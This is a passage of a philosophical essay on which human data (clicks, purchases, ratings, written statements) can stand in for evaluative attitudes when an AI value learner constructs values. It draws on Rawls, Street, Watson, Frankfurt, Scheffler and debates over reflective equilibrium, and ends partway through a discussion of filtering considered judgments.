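# Which human data can stand in for evaluative attitudes when an AI constructs values

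## What constructivists build values from and what machines can observe

Constructivism in ethics is the view that claims about value or reasons are true because they follow, by a suitable procedure, from the attitudes of those who value. The American philosopher John Rawls brought the term into moral theory with his Dewey Lectures of 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) traces a family of later views back to them. These views differ, but all start from evaluative attitudes, meaning states of mind in which a person takes something to be good, bad, worth doing or a reason for acting. Computer systems that learn values from people start instead from records of clicks, purchases, ratings and text. If such a system is to construct values in the philosophers' sense, some of those records have to stand in for the attitudes, and it is far from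 obvious which of them can.

Rawls's theory of justice shows the parts of a construction most plainly. He imagines representatives who choose principles of justice for a group of citizens from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides the citizens' personal characteristics and their ideas of a good life. The principles of justice are whatever principles the representatives would settle on. In this constructivist view, an answer is right because the procedure, correctly followed, led to it. Intuitionists, in the contrast that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) takes from Rawls, instead trust a procedure because it usually leads to an answer that was already right.

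Sharon Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that procedures don't adequately define constructivism. She defines it by the practical point of view, the standpoint of a creature that already takes some things to be valuable or to be reasons. On her account, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true when that person's standpoint entails it. In her example, a person who values counting blades of grass above everything else has a reason to buy a calculator, even though the value is odd.

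What "entails" means in such a case takes some care. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, put the person's plans and beliefs together in one set. The person ought to do a thing, they propose, if she does it in every possible world where her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans. The grass-counter plans to count blades of grass, and she believes that she needs a calculator for it and that buying one is in her power. In every world that fits all of this she buys the calculator, so she ought to buy it. Take away the plan to count and the "ought" goes too. (Where several means would serve, they loosen the test and let the best-ranked option count.)

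*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism as the claim that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Everyone agrees that broken bones are bad and that natural selection favoured creatures who thought so. To explain this match, the realist has to say that selection equipped our ancestors to notice an independent fact. The constructivist says that selection gave them the attitude, and that the badness consists in the attitude standing up to scrutiny from their other attitudes. People can still be wrong on this account. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would drop that judgment in reflective equilibrium, the state he reaches when he has adjusted his judgments and general principles until they agree.

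### The attitude each author starts from

Constructivists disagree about what to construct values from. According to Sebo's *What is Constructivism?* (2009), Rawls starts from considered moral judgments, Christine Korsgaard from reflective endorsement, Street from taking something to be a reason, and David Velleman from judgments about what it makes sense for one to do in causal and psychological terms.

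A considered judgment is, roughly, one that a person makes calmly, with relevant information and without a personal stake. Sebo's entry for Rawls is a simplification. Rawls treated the fit between considered judgments and principles as a way of justifying beliefs, and many kinds of theory share this method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether he would have called the search for that fit a constructive procedure. His own procedure starts from ideals of the citizen and of society that he did not construct, and he wrote that "we must have some material, as it were, from which to begin".

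Korsgaard begins from the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives one a reason to act. The desire has authority only if the principle behind it could bind every rational agent. She therefore constructs values from a person's endorsement of a desire after reflection, rather than from the desire itself, and people can want something without reflecting on it.

Street builds values from judgments that one thing counts in favour of another. Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, explains how Street distinguishes these judgments from ordinary beliefs and desires. Unlike ordinary beliefs, they necessarily motivate the person who holds them. They differ from desires because someone who judges that she has a reason to reach an end thereby judges that she has a reason to take the necessary means, whereas a desire carries no such commitment. Lenman doubts the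 distinction from desire and would count such judgments as a special kind of desire. Street's usage also varies, since her 2006 paper counts desires, feelings of approval and unreflective tendencies as evaluative attitudes, alongside full judgments. A designer who follows Street would therefore still have to decide whether to include desires such as a late-night craving.

How much the input attitudes affect the result depends on the kind of constructivism. Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity in herself and others or be incoherent. If she is right, part of the output is the same whatever attitudes go in. Street, a Humean, thinks the content of a person's reasons depends on contingent starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with a perfectly coherent Caligula who values other people's suffering. Humeans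 accept, and Kantians resist, the conclusion that he therefore has reasons to torture people. On the Humean view, a mistake about the input can affect any part of the result.

### What a value learner sees

Suppose Ana reads the news on her phone late at night. Over ten sessions, she opens outrage clips in eight and careful reporting in two. She also pays for a newspaper. She gave a thumbs-up to a chatbot reply that flattered her, and she wrote to a friend that she admires patient journalism.

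A value learner is a system that infers from human data what people value and acts on the result. The recorded human responses it uses, called signals, fall into four families, and Ana has left an example of each. The clips she opened are traces of behaviour, which people leave without meaning to communicate anything. Her subscription is a deliberate choice that cost her money. Her thumbs-up is a rating. Her letter belongs to the family of words, which includes everything from survey answers to essays.

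One way to use these signals is inverse reinforcement learning, which Gabriel (2020) describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Given a record of a person's behaviour but no stated goal, the system searches for a reward function, a numerical score, that would make the behaviour optimal. In its basic form, the method therefore assumes that the person acted well by her own standards. Economists similarly infer a "revealed preference", a ranking of options, from a person's choices.

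In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common formula for comparisons puts the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means the rater will almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring answer. The formula does not distinguish a rater who judged *a* to be better from one who merely enjoyed it more.

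Lenman's definition of constructivism gives grounds for denying that RLHF is a constructive procedure, even though RLHF derives a standard for answers from human responses. He requires a procedure that human beings could follow, that invokes ideals such as reasonableness, that determines what is correct instead of tracking it, and that addresses a practical concern. Fitting a curve to ratings invokes no such ideal. Similarly, in political philosophy, *Justice After Identity* (2026) grants that a system trained to maximise the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, but denies that this makes it aligned with justice.

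### Evidence and ingredients

If A is Ana's evaluative attitudes and P is the constructivist's procedure, then P(A) is what is valuable from Ana's standpoint. A value learner has no direct access to A. It has signals, S, and if it uses them in place of her attitudes, it computes P(S). P(S) is sure to agree with P(A) only if S matches A in every respect that affects P's result.

For the realist, there is a fact about value, V, that neither A nor S determines. Attitudes are evidence of V, much as a witness's testimony is evidence of a crime, and signals are less direct evidence. The realist can weigh a poor signal against moral argument or more reliable attitudes, and if people's errors are independent, a large sample will help cancel them out. A signal that completely misrepresents Ana's attitudes might even match V by luck.

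For a constructivist, a person's attitudes make the result true, so the wrong input yields a construction from something other than that person's values. Similarly, officials who carefully count the next town's ballots will get a winner, but not one this town elected. The constructivist can still treat signals as evidence of Ana's attitudes, and more and better data about her can improve the estimate. But there is no further fact behind her attitudes that a bad signal could get right by accident. A million strangers' clicks may improve a prediction of what Ana will open next, but they are not her attitudes.

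The procedure is partly meant to correct bad inputs, as the man with the low opinion of outsiders shows. But it does this by setting attitudes against one another, so they need contents that can conflict. Lenman reports a similar objection by Michael Ridge to starting from raw feelings, which is that pressure towards coherence has nothing to work on if the inputs have no content. The objection also applies to clicks. Ana's judgment that patient journalism is admirable can conflict with another of her judgments, but her opening of a clip conflicts with nothing until somebody translates it into a thought such as "this clip is worth my time", and then any conflict comes from the translation. T. M. Scanlon objects to constructivism about reasons on the ground that reflective equilibrium takes substantive judgments as inputs, so it cannot create all the facts about reasons. Whether or not that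 defeats Street, a machine that runs the procedure on Ana's behalf will have to get those judgments from somewhere, and any that it supplies itself are not hers.

Designers rarely say which of these views they have in mind. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) reports the argument that any AI which gives moral advice must implicitly take a side, and notes that a realist system might try to infer an "objectively true" human utility function from its dealings with people. It also raises a puzzle for the other side about why anyone would need an adviser if human attitudes already ground morality. The grass-counter suggests an answer, since she may have the plan and the belief without ever having put them together. A system could do that for her if it had the right plan.

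### Which attitude counts, and which signal shows it

The demand for better data involves two questions. The first is which attitude ought to count as input, a philosophical question on which Korsgaard and Street disagree. The second is which signal shows that a person has that attitude, and experiments can help answer it.

Data can be reliable evidence of an attitude that shouldn't count in constructing values, or weak evidence of one that should. Suppose that opening a clip always showed a craving for outrage. If cravings count, as Street's broad 2006 list allows, the app's record belongs in the construction. If only reflective endorsement counts, the record doesn't belong, however accurate it is. The admiration for patient journalism in Ana's letter seems to be the right sort of attitude on nearly every account, but she may have written that sentence because her friend is a reporter, and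 may not feel the admiration herself. More accurate prediction wouldn't settle whether cravings should count, nor would an argument about endorsement establish that Ana was sincere.

Gabriel argues that engineers cannot, by learning values from behaviour, avoid the question of which data a system should extract its conception of values from. A record of people's choices cannot settle that question, because people can choose badly. Gabriel does not write as a constructivist, but a constructivist can accept his point, provided that "badly" means badly by a standard that the choosers' own attitudes set.

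### Two senses of "constructed"

Psychologists use "constructed preference" in a different sense, to mean a preference that a person forms while answering a question, from whatever the question makes salient. "On-the-spot preference" is a less confusing name. Psychologists are explaining how people arrive at an answer, whereas constructivists are explaining what makes a claim about value true. The constructivist claim would stand even if everyone had a complete and settled list of preferences from birth.

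A preference formed on the spot may still be usable as input for constructing values, even if an accident of wording caused it. Street allows evaluative attitudes to have any cause, including natural selection, and holds that truth about value depends on the attitudes people have, "however we originally came to have them". It matters whether the person has the attitude and whether it would survive scrutiny from her other attitudes. When Ana works out an answer on the spot by consulting other things she cares about, she may be carrying out a small piece of the constructivist's own procedure. But an answer that would flip if the options came in another order is hardly an attitude of hers, and a system that builds on it is building partly on the questionnaire. Her thumbs-up for the flattering reply could be either kind of answer, and the stored record would be the same single positive rating.

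## Valuing compared with wanting, liking and endorsing

A positive rating such as Ana's thumbs-up could mean that she wanted a reply like that, liked reading it, endorsed it as a good answer, or valued it. To want something is to be disposed to try to get it, and to like it is to take pleasure in it. To endorse something is to approve of it, or of one's own desire for it, after reflection. On most accounts, valuing something involves more than wanting it, because it combines desire and emotion with a judgment that the thing merits them. Philosophers disagree about which of these parts valuing requires, so what a value learner should look for depends on who is right.

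### Wanting something and thinking it good

A squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, uses the case to show that people can desire what they don't value to any degree. The player sees no good in the injury, not even a small good that his other concerns outweigh.

Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex is worth having but that a celibate life is worth more, so he gives something up. The other thinks that his desires are the work of the devil, so in his own view he loses nothing. Records of the two men's behavior would look the same, so somebody would have to ask each man whether he counts abstinence as a loss.

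We also can't infer why a person wants something from what she wants. She may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. Watson therefore distinguishes valuing from mere desiring by the source of the want. He allows that a craving gives a person a kind of reason, but it is a reason to get rid of the craving, and a cold shower may do that as well as giving in.

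Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as defining a good and defensible life. The moment must be cool because some desires colour judgment while they last. Someone with such a desire may sincerely call its object worthwhile, even though they denied it an hour before and would deny it again an hour later. Watson is also wary of moral language. A person brought up to think divorce wicked may go on saying so, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson attributes this to upbringing and does not count it as valuing.

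A value learner that discarded every appetite would discard some of what people value. For example, people value dining partly because they get hungry, and many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules removed hunger for good.

Watson concedes that the distinction is hard to draw in terms of behaviour, because to value something is partly to want it. Still, if a person were never inclined to act on an alleged value, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against his having it. But Michael Smith's contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) discusses people who see all the good they could do but, through illness, exhaustion or despair, have no will to do it. Smith treats such states as interfering with the normal link between judging an option desirable and wanting it. If he is right, a depressed person's inactivity is poor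 evidence about her values.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), tries to explain what makes a desire a person's own without appealing to judgments about the good. People have desires about their desires. When someone wants a particular desire to move her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition and holds that she identifies with that desire. He was explaining freedom of the will, but the same structure can serve as an account of values.

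David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, which first appeared in the 1989 symposium with Smith, holds that something is a value just when people in ideal conditions would tend to value it. That definition needs an account of valuing that doesn't already mention value, and Lewis says that to value a thing is to desire to desire it. The more obvious answer is that to value a thing is to believe it valuable. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, reports that Lewis avoided this answer because he saw that it risks being circular unless it explains what believing something valuable consists in.

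Lewis's formula might appeal to an engineer because a system could simply ask people whether they want to want the thing they keep choosing, but it seems to fail in a case Frankfurt describes. A man who is curious about addiction would like to know what it is like to crave heroin. He wants to have the desire but has no wish to act on it. Lewis's formula, taken as it stands, implies that he values heroin. Frankfurt's second-order volition handles the case better, since the man doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

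Watson objects to the whole approach because second-order desires are still desires. Adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires, and a person might not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment to one desire settles the matter at every higher level, which Watson finds arbitrary. Watson also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of deliberation wrong, because people usually ask first which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only then, if at all, which desire they would like to be moved by.

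In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that Watson faces the regress too, because unless he can say why a person's considered ends are rational, he has only moved it from desires to values. This is a worse problem for a theory of rationality than for a constructivist like Street, who needs the starting values to be the person's own but doesn't claim that they are rational on independent grounds.

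### Street's normative judgments

Street's construction starts from normative judgments, in which a person takes something to be a reason. Guardo quotes her 2008 definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Roughly, X is a reason for someone to do Y when the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. The construction therefore tests normative judgments against other judgments of the same kind.

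Such judgments carry commitments. Street imagines a traveller who thinks she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. If she knows that flying is the only way, and says with full awareness that she has no reason at all to fly, then she isn't really judging that she has a reason to get to Rome. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, stresses that these commitments can depend on facts the person doesn't know. If the traveller hasn't heard that only a plane will get her there in time, her own judgment still implies that she has a reason to fly.

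This suggests that we could observe the attitude by telling the traveller about the plane and seeing whether she accepts that she has a reason to board it or gives up on going to Rome. A single click couldn't show this, but two questions in a row might. Street's later paper *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012) contrasts valuing with mere desire and adds that valuing involves a richer range of emotions.

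When two judgments conflict, Street gives priority to the one that is more deeply the person's own. For example, a woman thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long and healthy life, but she doesn't know that the chili contains nuts that could kill her. Her judgment about living takes priority because she holds it more strongly and it is more central to everything else she cares about. A system that followed this rule would need information about how a person's judgments relate to one another, as well as what they are.

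Depth cannot settle every conflict between judgments. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a diner who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She holds neither judgment deeply. Street holds that people who contradict themselves this directly, in full awareness, haven't made a genuine judgment, so the diner seems to have no reason to choose either lunch. The paper presents this as an objection to constructivism. A value learner that averages two contradictory answers could likewise produce a value where the person has none.

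Selim Berker finds it hard to tell what Street means by "judgment". His seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) lists three ambiguities in the word, and each reading calls for different data.

"Judgment" can mean the act of judging or the content that someone judges to be true. Evidence of the act has to show that a particular person made up her mind on a particular occasion. A thumbs-up may show that, but it records almost nothing about what she decided. A written sentence is far more useful for identifying the content, though its author may have been quoting somebody or joking.

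"Judgment" can mean either a mental state or an utterance. A transcript contains the judgments themselves if they are utterances, but if they are mental states, it is only testimony about them, and the speaker may be insincere. Sankaran proposes that a judgment's content depends on the reasoning practices of the speaker's community. If so, other people's usage would help determine what a speaker's judgment commits her to, but not which judgments she has made.

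Finally, a judgment can be occurrent (a thought someone is having now) or dispositional (a standing readiness to have that thought). A single timestamped answer is evidence of an occurrent judgment, but getting evidence of a dispositional one requires asking the person repeatedly, in different settings and moods.

Berker complains most about the confusion of act and content, which he says makes Street "maddeningly difficult" to interpret. Her theory seems to need contents, because entailment holds between contents. It also seems to need standing mental states, because the person must accept those contents, including many they aren't thinking about. Recording all this would take a statement of what the person thinks, some evidence that they mean it, and some evidence that they would say it again next month.

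### Emotions and the standards for them

In *Valuing* (2010), Samuel Scheffler describes valuing as a syndrome with four parts, which Kubala illustrates with opera. Someone who values going to the opera believes that it is valuable. She is prone to emotions about it, such as disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance. She experiences those emotions as merited. She also treats facts about opera as reasons when she decides what to do.

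Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), defines valuing something as having a complex of favourable attitudes towards it, governed by standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. Piper (1996), in *Making Sense of Value*, gives the example of parents who feel proud when their children succeed but indifferent when their children are in danger. Such parents don't value their children, but a system that observed them only when their children succeeded would wrongly conclude that they do.

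Anderson also requires people to express their valuing in ways that others can recognise by shared social norms. Piper thinks this is too strong. She describes a television commercial in which a man hands a woman a jewel box at a candlelit dinner. The woman expects a ring but finds a ceramic pin with a clown's face. The man has expressed himself badly, but he may still love her. Piper adds that Anderson wants societies to invent new norms when people can't use the old ones to express what they value on reflection, so people must be able to value things before those norms exist. A system trained to recognise only conventional signs of love or respect would miss people who show these attitudes in unusual ways.

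The emotional accounts also challenge Street's 2008 view, which, as Berker notes, equates valuing something with judging it valuable. Kubala describes Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of a person who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without any emotional investment in them. Watson similarly wrote in 1987 that his own early work had conflated valuing with judging good, and that judging good has "no invariable connection with motivation".

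Kubala argues that a person can also value something without believing it valuable. His character Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, studies the players, and is dejected when Germany loses the final. He thinks his disappointment is fitting, but still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. One could object that he values only the excitement of the tournament, so Kubala suggests checking whether his interest lasts after it ends. If it does, Rafael values football without believing it valuable, which contradicts Scheffler's claim that valuing requires that belief. In that case, a sincere list of what Rafael considers valuable would omit something he values.

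The accounts differ in what an observer would have to find, and each has its own likely false positive.

| Account | What would count as observing valuing | What an observer could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | In a calm moment, the person defends the thing as part of a good life and would count giving it up as a loss | A moral phrase repeated from upbringing |
| Frankfurt and Lewis | She wants to have the desire, or wants it to move her, and tries to keep it | Curiosity about what the desire feels like |
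| Street | On learning of a necessary means, she accepts a reason to take it or drops the end | Agreement with a sentence from which she draws no conclusions |
| Scheffler | Her feelings follow the thing's fortunes, she thinks them fitting, and she gives it weight in decisions | Enjoyment of the company or atmosphere |
| Anderson | She responds to it across many situations in ways that others recognise as love, respect or admiration | Politeness |

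### The addict, Huckleberry Finn and dementia

Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug and hates doing so. He desires both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The case supports Frankfurt and Lewis, and it supports Watson equally well, since the craving persists whatever the addict judges to be worth doing. It counts against reading values directly from choices. An economist might reply that the addict prefers the drug, all things considered, and that his protests require no sacrifice. But if he also pays for treatment, or asks his friends to keep him away from his dealer, then his choices conflict, and we need a further account of which ones express his values.

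Street's verdict on the addict's craving depends on which attitudes she counts. If only judgments about reasons count, the craving is excluded from the start. The broader list from 2006 includes it, so the addict's other attitudes have to defeat it. His concern for his health supports his plans for work and family, while the craving supports very little. But the craving is strong, and Street measures an attitude's depth by both its strength and its centrality, without specifying how much weight each should get.

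Huckleberry Finn presents the opposite difficulty. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he decides to turn him in. But when slave-hunters ask who is on the raft, Huck lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he blames himself for being weak. Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), sees a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which Huck makes no moral judgment that supports his sympathy. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks that Huck has come to respond to Jim as a person, and so acts for a good moral reason even though he couldn't state it.

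If Arpaly is right, the case favours accounts that look at emotions and at what a person treats as a reason. It is awkward for Frankfurt's and Lewis's accounts, because Huck wishes that his conscience had moved him. Watson's test of what a person would say in a cool moment might not help either, since a calm Huck would probably recite the morality of his town. Watson can answer that this morality is only a product of upbringing, like the belief that divorce is wicked, and that people can be expected to feel guilty when they defy it. Smith's distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it allows a similar reply, but Huck's guilt makes it hard to say that he hasn't embraced the norm at all.

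Street has a reply too, because her list of evaluative attitudes includes unconscious judgments, and Huck may unconsciously take Jim's humanity as a reason to protect him. Scheffler could say that Huck values Jim, whom he thinks well of, rather than the act of hiding him. But Scheffler also requires that Huck experience his feelings as merited, and Huck is ashamed of them. Kubala reads this requirement more loosely, so that an emotion can feel appropriate even to someone who sees no value in its object. The squash player's rage may also feel appropriate, though, so the looser reading probably needs a further test, such as whether the feeling lasts.

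Words are better evidence than conduct of what the addict values, but the reverse is true for Huck. A value learner that always ranked one kind of evidence above the other would be wrong about either the addict or Huck.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things even when they have lost much of their power to reflect and can no longer grasp their lives as a whole. They may take pride in doing something well, feel ashamed when they fail, and think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Her cases favour Scheffler's and Anderson's accounts over any that requires a person to survey her desires or set out a conception of the good life. They also fit Watson's remark about loss better than they fit his official definition.

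The main rival reply is that the patient's real values are the ones she held before the illness. Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) gives authority to a person's earlier convictions about her life as a whole, even when her present wishes conflict with them. A system following Dworkin would rely on old letters and instructions, while one following Jaworska would watch what the patient cares about now. Jaworska also thinks carers can help patients act on values they can no longer act on alone. Street's theory allows for this, since the traveller has a reason to fly before anyone tells her about the plane.

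Together, the cases count most heavily against requiring explicit reflection or explicit belief, but they don't show that any feeling is enough. The constructivist's procedure needs attitudes with content, which a bare craving doesn't supply. Scheffler's third condition supplies some, because someone who feels disappointed and takes the disappointment as merited already treats the loss as bad, and that thought can conflict with other thoughts.

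### From what someone values to what she ought to do

Suppose that a system had identified everyone's values perfectly. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), argue that it still couldn't read off from them how it ought to behave. Their objection applies to machines an old principle from David Hume, and one can set it out in four steps:

1. A value learner's data describe what people do, say, prefer and value.
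2. Descriptions of that kind state how things are.
3. Statements about how things are do not, by themselves, entail any statement about what ought to be done.
4. Therefore a value learner's data do not, by themselves, entail any statement about what ought to be done.

Even if nearly everyone in a town pays bribes and approves of doing so, that doesn't mean a machine should offer bribes. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose that designers state ethical principles independently of data about people, then use the data to work out what the principles require in a given situation.

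A constructivist can accept that no "ought" follows from a description alone, and deny that her argument starts from one. An observer might write that the traveller judges that she must get to Rome, but the traveller doesn't reason from that description of her psychology. She starts from the thought that she must get to Rome, adds the fact about planes, and concludes that she has a reason to fly. Her starting point already contains an "ought". Schwartz and Velasco build their test for "ought" on the same idea.

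Berker breaks Street's argument into steps to show where this reply needs support. A traveller who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and attends to the fact that she must fly, will judge that she has a reason to fly. Even if she doesn't know that she must fly, she has a reason to fly by the standards of her own judgments. So the judgment that she has a reason to fly withstands scrutiny from her other judgments. Street then concludes that she *has* a reason to fly. Berker grants that the earlier steps may be true simply because of what judging is, but he thinks this conclusion requires a substantive normative assumption.

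To show this, he changes whose reasons the judgment concerns. Suppose that Alice judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that Ben would have to fly. From Alice's standpoint, Ben has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he actually has one. The earlier steps work equally well here, so something else must explain why the conclusion holds when people judge their own reasons. Street offers such an explanation when she defends giving priority to deep judgments. She says that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that the agent is in an important sense to be identified with her strongest and most central values. Berker answers that the step from who someone is to what she has reason to do is itself a normative assumption.

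Berker seems right about this, but the point does limited damage to constructivism. Constructivism can serve as the assumption that links facts about attitudes to an "ought", and a designer who accepts it has an answer to Kim, Hooker and Donaldson. But she has to defend it with philosophical argument, because data about what people value can't establish it. Constructivism also justifies only inferences from attitudes in which a person already takes something to be a reason or to be good. The traveller's reasoning, for example, would not work if she began from a habit of opening airline websites.

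Even then, the conclusion is about the traveller's reasons. Whether a machine ought to book her flight is a separate question, and for Street the answer would have to follow from the standpoint of whoever builds or runs the machine. The case of Alice and Ben is relevant to ratings because companies often ask one group of people to judge which answers would be best for another. A rater who thinks a stranger should get a cautious answer is making a normative judgment of her own. On Street's theory, that judgment doesn't give the stranger any reason to want caution.

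## Considered judgments and whether the rest should be filtered out

People later disown some of their judgments, often because they were tired, angry or hoping to gain something when they made them. Rawls wanted to keep such judgments out of moral theory from the start and admit only considered judgments, which people make in circumstances where the usual excuses for a mistake don't apply. A company that collects ratings can likewise discard the hasty and careless ones, or it can keep them all and rely on later steps to deal with them.

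### Rawls's conditions

Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, find four conditions for a considered judgment in Rawls's theory of justice. The person wants to judge correctly, is clear-headed and calm, and has nothing to gain or lose by judging either way. She also either judges with some confidence and without hesitating, or sticks to the same judgment over time.

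These are modest demands. Instead of a wish to judge correctly, Rawls will accept the mere absence of a wish to judge incorrectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up the conditions as the ability, opportunity and desire to make the right decision, and counts being reasonably well informed as part of the ability. Berker's seminar handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) makes ignorance of the relevant facts a separate ground for excluding a judgment. It also excludes any judgment that is hesitant or unstable, whereas on Rechnitzer and Schmidt's wording a hesitant judgment can count if it is constant. Their wording, unlike Berker's, would therefore admit the judgment of someone who has wavered over a question for ten years but always come down on the same side.

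Rawls had asked for much more in his 1951 paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where he selected the people first and then their judgments. A competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for her own biases. She can also imagine each competing interest as if it were hers. Her principles and verdicts don't count towards her competence, because Rawls wanted to test principles against the verdicts of competent judges, and choosing the judges by their principles would have made the test circular.

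A competent judge's verdict must still meet seven conditions. The judge must be safe from any consequences of the verdict and have nothing to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and everyone concerned must have had a chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain. Other competent judges, at other times and places, must decide similar cases the same way. The verdict must not come from consciously applying an ethical principle.

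Some of these conditions would exclude most or all of a modern dataset. Requiring real conflicts and agreement among competent people rules out every hypothetical dilemma in a questionnaire and any question on which competent people disagree. The agreement requirement suits a theory of justice better than it suits Street's constructivism, because keeping only widely shared attitudes would remove much of what distinguishes one person's standpoint from another's.

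Rawls later dropped the ban on consciously applied principles, as Berker notes in *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007). The worry behind the ban still applies to ratings, because if a company gives its raters a rulebook and they follow it, a model fitted to their ratings will partly recover the rulebook. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* similarly recommends public opinion over philosophers' opinions as a source of judgments about cases, because philosophers' commitment to principles may taint their verdicts.

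Rechnitzer and Schmidt call the conditions a weak filter, which removes judgments with obvious errors. A strong filter would admit only judgments that we already have positive reasons to believe. Passing the weak filter does not show that a judgment is true or give it any justification. The judgment can gain justification only by fitting with the person's other judgments, with principles and with the relevant arguments.

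Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, suggests what errors the filter could catch if, as constructivists hold, there is no independent moral truth. He thinks the main virtue of a considered judgment is stability under reflection. A judgment that someone makes in fright doesn't count unless she still stands by it once she has calmed down. On this account, filtering is a way of predicting which judgments a person will keep, and it can exclude some that she would keep or admit some that she would later drop.

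### A calm and confident judgment in favour of random killing

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that the filter is too weak. Someone could judge, calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, that "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly", and this would count as a considered judgment. She could then keep it and adjust her other beliefs to fit, and she would have followed the method without error. Kelly and McGrath think a method is faulty if following it perfectly can lead to an unreasonable view.

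Kelly and McGrath compare reflective equilibrium with the case of a person who starts out with baseless opinions about fruit flies and then studies the flies by the best scientific procedures. We would expect the procedures to remove those opinions, and if one survived, it would no longer be unreasonable to hold it. We can't expect the same of reflective equilibrium, so Kelly and McGrath conclude that the starting judgments need some credibility of their own. Reflective equilibrium can't show which judgments have that credibility, so another method is needed to identify them.

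Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, doubts that science does any better. To make the scientific case as vivid as the moral one, he imagines that the student believes God created fruit flies within the last 10,000 years and that religion forbids her to consider evidence against this. Careful study of the flies wouldn't make those beliefs reasonable. Knight adds that reflective equilibrium doesn't lead anyone to the judgment about killing, because the person already held it, and that any complaint should be about the life that led her to it. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it won't reassure an engineer who wants to know what will happen to such judgments in her data.

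Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer that the judgment in favor of random killing would almost certainly not survive. The person who holds it can't keep it without weighing the arguments against it, including those from human rights and the Golden Rule, and the rival principles of people she regards as her equals or as experts. It is hard to think of even one argument for random killing whose premises are all credible. They concede that they can't rule out its surviving. If it did, they say, she could explain why it had looked absurd and how to defend it. On their view it would then be reasonable for her, though other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on that.

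Lenman's reply is more fundamental, because he rejects the assumption that moral inquiry tries to discover facts that exist independently of us. He cites Bernard Williams, who held that the intuitions in reflective equilibrium have to be ours but don't have to be correct in some ultimate sense. A constructivist who accepts this doesn't need a strong filter, though she may have to accept the coherent Caligula. Lenman softens that conclusion by treating moral inquiry as a shared search for rules that everyone involved can accept, since many people are unlikely to accept a defense of random killing.

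If the inputs have to be ours, however, a value learner has to distinguish judgments that people hold from ratings that reflect nobody's view. A sincere judgment in favour of random killing looks the same in the data as an identical rating from a bored worker who pressed the wrong button, but only the first is someone's judgment. Lenman's constructivist therefore has to check whether anyone holds a judgment, though not whether it is true.

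### Judgments that the filter throws away

Many defenders of reflective equilibrium have the opposite complaint, that the filter excludes too much. They usually object to the confidence condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz argued that reflection will probably lead us to give up judgments in which we have little confidence, but that this is no reason to dismiss them beforehand. Knight calls the condition "quite gratuitous". Suppose someone firmly believes that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism and believes, less firmly, in privacy, public trials and a limit on detention without trial. If the filter admits only her firm belief, her principles will permit almost any breach of civil rights, contrary to most of what she thinks.

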